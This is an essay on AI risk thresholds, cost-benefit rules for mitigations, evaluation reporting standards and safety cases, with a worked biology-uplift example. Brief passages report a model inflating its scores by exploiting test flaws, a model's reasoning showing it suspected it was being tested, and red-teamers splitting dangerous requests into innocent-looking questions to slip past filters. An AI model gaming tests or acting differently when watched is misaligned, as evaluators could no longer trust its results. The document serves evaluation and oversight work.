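Other industries have published numbers for acceptable risk for decades. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it gives a member of the public more than a one in 10,000 chance of dying each year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

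An AI regulator couldn't simply copy a risk limit from another industry, because these limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators are also especially averse to large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, but a hundred times lower, one in 10 million, for an accident that kills 100.

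*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a similar approach for certifying AI systems. First, a public authority announces the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions the system has to handle. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the announced rate. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit. Society tolerates some deaths at legal speeds because it also wants to travel quickly. Engineers can estimate how many people will die at each speed, but they can't tell from those estimates alone which speed is right.

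The proposal is attractive because it separates the choice of limit from the test. But the test measures how often random variations in the input, such as glare on a car's camera, make the system fail, and it explicitly leaves out deliberate attacks. A filter might fail on only one in a billion random questions, but an attacker would look for that question. The method also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, which often isn't true when testers add random typing errors to a language model's input. The method would therefore suit an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl's own example, much better than the biology case.

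Developers now mostly set their own risk limits, despite their conflict of interest. Independent experts could explain what a limit of one in 1,000 would mean in practice, but they have no special standing to accept that risk for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate choice, partly because companies have poor incentives to consider harm to outsiders. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals to involve the public or panels drawn from several groups.

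Aviation's target came from decades of expert deliberation followed by a public commitment, rather than from a popular vote. An AI regulator could work faster by asking experts for a few possible limits, publishing what each would allow and cost, taking comments, and choosing one. Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Governments have been slow to choose even imperfect ones. In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds for severe AI risks before the next international summit, but the EU's Code of Practice still leaves each developer to define its own.

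### A rule for choosing a mitigation

A threshold doesn't tell a developer whether a particular mitigation is worth its cost. A simple rule is to adopt the mitigation if

*p* × *L* × *e* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody does anything, *e* is the share of that loss the mitigation would avert, and *C* is what the mitigation costs. The left side is the loss that the mitigation averts on average.

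Suppose the developer in the biology case is considering account monitoring. All the figures are invented. An outbreak would cause a loss of $10 billion, and monitoring would avert 60% of it at a cost of $60 million, including lost business. If the danger is real, monitoring saves $6 billion. It is therefore worth its cost if the probability of danger is above 1%, since 1% of $6 billion is $60 million. At a probability of 3%, monitoring averts an average loss of $180 million, three times its cost. At 0.5%, it averts only $30 million, and the developer would do better to spend the money on another danger.

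The break-even probability depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Loss if the danger is real | Break-even probability | Adopt monitoring if the probability is 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 100% | No |
| $500 million | 20% | No |
| $1 billion | 10% | No |
| $10 billion | 1% | Yes |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | Yes |

This is why a company and the public can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose the outbreak would cost the public $10 billion, but the company would lose only $500 million in lawsuits and lost business. If both accept the assessor's estimate of 5%, monitoring averts an average loss of $300 million for the public but only $15 million for the company. The company can honestly conclude that monitoring isn't worth $60 million. The two would disagree at any probability between 1% and 20%, so more testing wouldn't settle the matter unless it moved the estimate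 outside that range.

Liability could narrow the gap. If the company had to pay for $5 billion of the damage, its break-even probability would fall to 2%. But a disaster could bankrupt the company, so the law might also have to require insurance.

Monitoring is less useful if attackers can switch to a rival's model, which is the marginal-risk argument. It might then avert only 10% of the loss instead of 60%, which would raise the public's break-even probability from 1% to 6%. A regulator that could require monitoring across the industry would have good reason to use the 60% figure, since attackers would have fewer unmonitored models to switch to.

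Assessors could estimate the probability of harm and how well the mitigation works, the developer could report what the mitigation costs, and a public body could decide how to value the loss. If the public body published its figure before the tests, the developer couldn't lower it after seeing a high probability. The developer could still exaggerate the mitigation's cost, so someone would have to check that.

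### Where the rule is less useful

Often nobody knows the probability. Suppose three experts put it at 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. Two estimates are below the 1% break-even point, so a majority vote would reject monitoring. But the average is about 1.9%, which would justify it. The rule doesn't specify which method to use, and a developer that chose one after seeing the estimates could get the answer it wanted.

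The break-even probability is still helpful, because judging whether the danger is more or less likely than 1% can be easier than giving an exact figure. A regulator could require monitoring unless the developer made a good argument that the probability was below 1%. If the estimates were especially shaky, the regulator could add a margin of safety by requiring an argument that the probability was below 0.5%. Choosing the margin would itself be a value judgement, like those that chemical assessors make about ambiguous evidence.

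Irreversible decisions need extra care because the developer can't correct them when it learns more. Suppose the probability of danger is only 0.5%, too low to justify monitoring, but the developer plans to publish the model's weights. It could wait six months, at a cost of $10 million, for a study that would reliably show whether the danger is real. If it is, the developer keeps the weights private and avoids the whole $10 billion loss. The delay averts an expected loss of $50 million, five times its cost. The rule therefore favors waiting, but the developer will only reach that result if it includes waiting among the options it compares.

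The rule gives little guidance on the very worst outcomes. If the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, monitoring would be worthwhile at a probability of one in a million, but nobody can distinguish that from one in 10 million by testing a language model. With a large enough loss, the rule would justify almost any precaution against almost any story about how a model might cause a disaster, so decision-makers would also have to judge how plausible the story is.

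The rule also adds up costs and benefits without regard to who bears or receives them. Monitoring might inconvenience hospital laboratories in one country and prevent deaths in another. A release might be worth billions to a company's shareholders and customers while exposing people who never use AI to a small risk of death. Under the rule, a large enough benefit to the shareholders and customers can outweigh any harm to the people exposed, even if those people get nothing in return.

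Britain's nuclear limits partly address this by capping the risk to a member of the public, however cheap the electricity is. A regulator could likewise set a maximum risk that no AI developer may exceed, whatever the benefits, and developers would use the rule to decide how far below that maximum to reduce the risk.

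## What an evaluation report needs to contain

A limit on risk is only useful if someone can tell from the test results whether a model is within it. Critics complain that developers often publish results that don't support their conclusions. In spring 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that its models were on the verge of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which implied that its new model, o3, could not yet do so. But o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not explain why a model with those scores was still below the threshold, or what score would have put it above the threshold.

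Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same period, included no human scores. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added them and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. On one test the experts had answered a harder version, so that comparison favours the model. Google may still have been right that Gemini was not dangerous, because a model can answer virologists' questions well and be of little use to a beginner who keeps contaminating the samples. But Google gave readers only the scores, when they also needed to see that argument.

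The same researchers checked these two reports and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. At least one of the three developers at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so companies could make much of the improvement by copying each other. None met the other seven. No developer gave an example question or a full account of how its testers got the model to perform, and none said specifically what result would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because a test can support a conclusion only if some results would have counted against it.

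Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse. The first version of STREAM covers only sets of questions and tasks with scored answers. It leaves out volunteer studies and attempts to break safeguards, which provide most of the evidence in the biology case.

### How the testers ran the test

A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by giving it several attempts instead of one.

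The form of the questions can also affect the results. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's creators later gave both models a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably hidden o3's improvement over o1.

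OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing, such as the most a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or which of two models is better. A fair comparison requires the same set-up for both models, while a test of the most a model can do requires the best set-up the testers can build. The set-up includes the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps.

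Evaluators should also report how much computing they used. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, allowing models ten times as much text to work with improved their performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest amount tested, so the score was a minimum. OpenAI also suggests reporting the average cost of a success, which can make a low success rate look more worrying. If one attempt in 50 works and each attempt costs $2, an attacker pays about $100 per success.

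Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

A model may also behave differently if it realises it is being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its skills or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in a control condition. Its good behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if it thought nobody was checking. A report should state whether the evaluators looked for such signs, because otherwise readers can't tell whether there were none or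 nobody looked.

OpenAI's advice is sensible, though the company has some stake in the details. It asks evaluators to run at least one test of its models through Codex, its own coding product. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, as opposed to abilities and safeguards.

### Who tested the model, and with what access

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) asks for information about the evaluators as well as the test. An audit card would cover who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each item, the evaluators would justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

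The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models from zero to two on each point. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for describing the evaluators' access and 0.15 for explaining how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. They disclosed least about this last point, although the experiment in Gujarat showed how much payment can matter. The scores measure openness rather than quality, so an evaluator could get full marks for the item on review by explaining why nobody had reviewed the work.

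### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Outside evaluators mostly tested only the protected version. The researchers argue that a decision-maker needs both results, because the same result can call for different responses depending on the other one:

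| | The protected model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Testers found no dangerous ability** | Release is probably safe, even with open weights | Release may be safe, but the developer should fix the safeguards before its next model |
| **Testers found a dangerous ability** | The developer may offer the model through its own servers, but should not publish the weights | The developer should strengthen the safeguards before any release |

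The table shows why a high refusal rate alone can't justify publishing a model's weights, since users could remove the refusals. It is less helpful when the results are uncertain. A developer can't choose a row if its study doesn't establish whether the model has a dangerous ability, and choosing a column requires deciding how much effort an attacker would make.

### From the results to a safety claim

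A developer that argues from test results to safety has to make assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to list these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, they discuss three:

- The testers have considered every route to harm that an attacker might find.
- Anyone who fails the safe stand-in task would also fail the dangerous one.
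- The testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

In the biology case, the second assumption would be false if an attacker could hire a trained technician for the steps that beginners fail. A study of beginners might then find that the model gave them little help, even though it would help the attacker with everything else.

Barnett and Thiergart think that if a developer can't justify its assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the test itself, and that regulators could halt development. They also think many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so a strict rule could halt work on many harmless models. Disclosing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators couldn't halt development, because decision-makers would learn where the argument was weakest.

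A safety case combines the results and assumptions into a single argument. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) describe four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, the controls around it would prevent one, it can be trusted not to cause one, or a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. They expect developers to rely more on the later arguments as models improve. The developer in the biology case might begin by arguing that its model can't help beginners much. If the volunteer study undermines that argument, the developer has to argue that its filter and monitoring would stop beginners from misusing the model, and it needs evidence other than the volunteer study to support this.

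People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that an independent team write an opposing document, called a risk case, and that the regulator read both before deciding. They compare this to putting the model on trial. They draw on Charles Haddon-Cave, whose inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, proposed risk cases as a way to make people look for possible failures.

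Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who research safety engineering and law at the University of York, are unimpressed by pairing risk cases with safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them, and that bodies such as the Ministry of Defence reviewed the idea and rejected it. This history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the pairing would fail for AI, where people disagree much more about what could go wrong. The pairing would be difficult in practice because the opposing team would need nearly as much access and skill as the developer's own staff. A short written objection from an independent assessor would take less work and might catch the worst omissions.

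Their broader criticism is more persuasive. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until they retire the system. AI developers tend to write theirs when the model is finished. By then it is too late for some of the best mitigations, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. A safety case written too late to change the design may become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify what the company has already decided.

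### When to stop testing, and when to start again

Testers could always learn more, so someone has to decide when they have done enough. EU law requires a regulator's demands to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) turns this principle into three questions about a test. Does it provide enough information about the risk? Could a less burdensome test provide as much? Is the burden reasonable, given how dangerous the model might be? For the first question, the paper proposes checking whether the test is realistic, sensitive to changes in ability, specific to the risk, and scientifically rigorous.

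Mougan and colleagues, several of whom work at the EU's AI Office, suggest starting with cheap tests. A model that can't exploit a software flaw when testers point to the faulty lines is unlikely to find and exploit one unaided, so testers may be able to stop there. If the model succeeds, they move on to more realistic and expensive tests. This would save a lot of effort, but a model's failure on a cheap test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to get it to succeed, as the repeat of Meta's tests showed. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for weighing what a test reveals against the burden of running it.

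A report should explain why the testers stopped. A decision-maker should trust a reassuring result much less if testing ended because the release date arrived than if the testers had reached a confident answer.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer that has signed the safety chapter must describe, in its report to the AI Office, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer must update the report. If the developer's own change would cause the condition, it must finish the update before releasing the change.

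The Code also requires a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and at least five randomly selected examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents developers from picking only examples in which the model looked harmless. Developers must give all this information to the AI Office, but they don't have to publish it all.

### Two decision tables from medicine

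Even a thorough report can leave an executive or official unsure what to do. Medicine has two standard tables for connecting evidence to a decision. The developer in the biology case switched off the experiment-design software for biology pending a new study, and it could use these tables to decide whether to restore it.

The first table comes from the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023). In each of the first four rows, reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. The last row brings the others together.

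| FDA's row | For a drug | For the laboratory software |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | How serious the disease is, and for whom | How badly hospital laboratories need help with their backlog |
| Current treatment options | How well existing treatments work | How well existing software does the job |
| Benefit | How much the drug helped patients in trials | How much faster laboratories work with the software |
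| Risk and risk management | What harm the drug does, and whether warnings or monitoring would reduce it | How much the software helps attackers, and how well the filter and monitoring stop them |
| Conclusions regarding benefit-risk | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks | Whether the benefits justify the residual risk |

Including the information in the first two rows would improve most AI safety reports, which tend to describe a model's dangers but include little about who needs it. This information also affects how much uncertainty is tolerable. The FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than about a drug for a mild disease with several good treatments. By the same reasoning, a developer could take a slightly greater risk to help hospitals that have no alternative than to add a feature that its rivals already offer.

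Opioid painkillers are a closer comparison with AI than most drugs, which mainly endanger the patients who take them. For opioids, the FDA also considers the danger that people other than the patient will misuse them.

The second table is the evidence-to-decision framework from GRADE, a system that panels use when writing medical guidelines. It compares one option with another, so it suits a choice between mitigations better than the FDA's table does. *Developing Evidence to Decision Frameworks and an Interactive Evidence to Decision Tool* gives twelve criteria. Here they are applied to restoring the software for verified laboratories, compared with leaving it off:

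| GRADE's criterion | Question for the developer |
|---|---|
| Problem | Does the backlog in hospital laboratories matter enough to act on? |
| Desirable effects | How much faster would laboratories work? |
| Undesirable effects | How much would the risk of an outbreak rise? |
| Certainty of the evidence of effects | How good are the studies behind those two answers? |
| Values | Do people disagree about how to weigh faster tests against a small risk of disaster? |
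| Balance of effects | Taking all this together, which option is better? |
| Resources required | What would it cost to verify and monitor the laboratories? |
| Certainty of evidence of required resources | How reliable are those cost estimates? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Is the improvement worth the money? |
| Equity | Would small or poor laboratories struggle to get verified? |
| Acceptability | Would hospitals, regulators and the public accept the arrangement? |
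| Feasibility | Can the developer check identities reliably? |

GRADE's most useful feature is that it separates the size of an effect from the certainty of the evidence. In the version in *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a panel can rate a harm as trivial, small, moderate or large, or answer "varies" or "don't know". It then rates the certainty of the evidence from very low to high. An AI assessor could use the same ratings to report that a possible harm is large but the evidence for it is poor, which a single label such as "medium risk" would not show.

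Some rows work badly. *Evidence-to-decision frameworks*, a review of their use in environmental health, finds that guideline writers use "values and preferences" without a clear or consistent meaning. It also questions the row on whether the problem is a priority, because a panel has usually settled that before it starts. An AI version could drop the priority row and add one on consent. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* reports that a Swedish group wanted a separate row for individual autonomy, which GRADE treats as part of acceptability. A separate row seems right for AI, since the people exposed to the risk of an outbreak can't opt out.

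### Findings, options or a recommendation

An assessor could report only the findings, add a list of mitigation options with the residual risk of each, or also recommend one. Reporting only the findings keeps the assessor out of decisions about values. It also suits short external evaluations, where the assessor may know that a filter is weak but not what other protections the developer has. But findings alone are easy to misread or ignore, and the reader who has to work out what they mean for the decision may understand the test less well than the assessor does.

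A recommendation is harder to ignore, but it requires the assessor to make judgments about costs and acceptable risk that are better left to others. If the recommendation is impractical, the developer may use that as an excuse to dismiss the finding too.

Listing the mitigation options is usually best, because the decision-maker can see what they would have to give up for a little more safety. This takes more work than reporting a finding, and many of the estimates will be rough, so the assessor should mark which numbers are measured and which are judgements.

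If a regulator has already set a limit on risk, the assessor can also report which options meet it and by what margin. An assessor who finds an immediate danger should go further and recommend a halt.

### The biology case in numbers

Suppose the developer's new study measures hands-on technique. In it, 100 beginners are each asked to grow the harmless microbe in a real laboratory. Half use the model with the laboratory software and with its refusals turned off, and the other half use a search engine. All the figures here are invented.

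With the model, 20 of the 50 beginners succeed, or 40%. Without it, 12 of the 50 succeed, or 24%. The difference, which evaluators call uplift, is 16 percentage points. But another 100 volunteers would have given a somewhat different result, so the developer calculates a 95% confidence interval:

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 50 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 50) = 0.16 ± 0.18

The interval runs from about −2 to 34 points. If the developer repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true uplift.

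The developer could now truthfully write either of two sentences:

- "The study found no statistically significant uplift."
- "The study could not exclude an uplift of up to 34 points."

The first sentence is true because the interval includes zero. Suppose the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that raises beginners' success by at least 10 points. An executive who reads only the first sentence will probably conclude that the model is below the threshold and restore the software, while one who reads only the second will probably leave the software off.

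The first sentence is the more misleading of the two, because the best estimate, 16 points, is above the threshold. Without other evidence about the model, these results would make it about 74% likely that the true uplift was more than 10 points, and about 96% likely that the model helped at all. The study was also so small that, even if the true uplift were 16 points, it would produce no statistically significant result about 60% of the time. A developer that wanted to report "no significant uplift" could make that result more likely by recruiting fewer volunteers.

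A larger study would help but might still be inconclusive. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from 7 to 25 points. The developer could then be confident that the model helped beginners, but not that it had crossed the threshold. The framework therefore needs a rule for intervals that contain the threshold.

The developer also has evidence about the safeguards. Its testers try 300 times to get past the filter and account monitoring by splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions, and every attempt fails. If such attempts worked 1% of the time, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be only about 5% (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the true success rate is below 1%. When every attempt fails, statisticians can approximate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of attempts.

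A rate below 1% could still be dangerous. If one attempt in 1,000 worked, the testers would see 300 straight failures about 74% of the time. An attacker who automated 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer blocked the account first.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent. If the testers had tried ten ideas, with 30 slight variations of each that all worked or failed together, they would have only ten independent failures, and the upper limit would be about 26% instead of 1%. Either limit applies only to attempts of the same kind. The testers worked from one account at a time, so their result provides almost no evidence about an attacker who spreads the questions over several accounts, and none about a thief who copies the weights.

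To estimate the risk of an outbreak, the assessors need information from outside both tests. They expect beginners to make two serious attempts a year. For their central estimate, they use the measured uplift of 16 points and assume that one in 100 of the extra successes with the harmless microbe would correspond to an outbreak with a dangerous one. Without safeguards, the software would add 2 × 0.16 × 0.01, or about one in 300, to the yearly probability of an outbreak. For a cautious estimate, they use an uplift of 34 points and assume one in 20, which gives about one in 30. Most of the gap between the two estimates comes from the assumed fraction, so a larger volunteer study would remove only part of it.

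### A one-page report

The decision-maker could receive the following page, with the data, the methods and examples of the model's answers attached.

The decision is whether to restore the laboratory software for biology, and for whom. The regulator allows an added risk of at most one outbreak in 1,000 years.

The evaluators found that 20 of 50 beginners grew the harmless microbe using the software with the model's refusals off, compared with 12 of 50 using a search engine. All 300 single-account attempts to get past the filter and monitoring failed.

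**Uncertainty:** The best estimate of the uplift is 16 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 34. If the 300 tested attempts were independent, similar attempts probably succeed less than 1% of the time. The inference from the harmless microbe to an outbreak rests on expert judgement.

An outside laboratory ran the volunteer study for a fixed fee. The developer's own staff tested the safeguards by trying to break them, and nobody has repeated those tests.

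The study did not test attacks from several accounts, help for people with some training, or theft of the weights. Nobody checked whether the model recognised the study as a test. If it did, it may have helped the volunteers less than it would help a real attacker.

**Options:**

| Option | Added yearly risk of an outbreak: central estimate | Cautious estimate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software off | None | None | Hospital laboratories keep their backlog |
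| Leave it off for three months and test 400 more volunteers | None during the study | None during the study | The study, and a longer wait for hospitals |
| Restore it for verified laboratories | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 3,000 | Identity checks, which small laboratories may find hard to pass |
| Restore it for everyone, with the filter and monitoring | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 60 | Some harmless questions blocked |
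| For comparison: restore it for everyone without safeguards | 1 in 300 | 1 in 30 | |

The figures for verified laboratories assume one attacker in 100 gets access. The figures for everyone assume the safeguards stop nine attackers in ten on the central estimate and half on the cautious one, because determined attackers would try methods the testers did not. Restoring the software for everyone, with safeguards, meets the regulator's limit on the central estimate but not the cautious one. The first three options meet it on both.

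This assessment expires after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, connects it to another tool or weakens a safeguard, or if anyone gets past the filter.

Two people dissent from these estimates. One assessor thinks even the cautious estimate is too low, because the software corrects users' mistakes as they work. This assessor would leave the software off until the larger study is finished. The developer's head of biology thinks both estimates are too high, because the harmless microbe is much easier to grow than a dangerous one.
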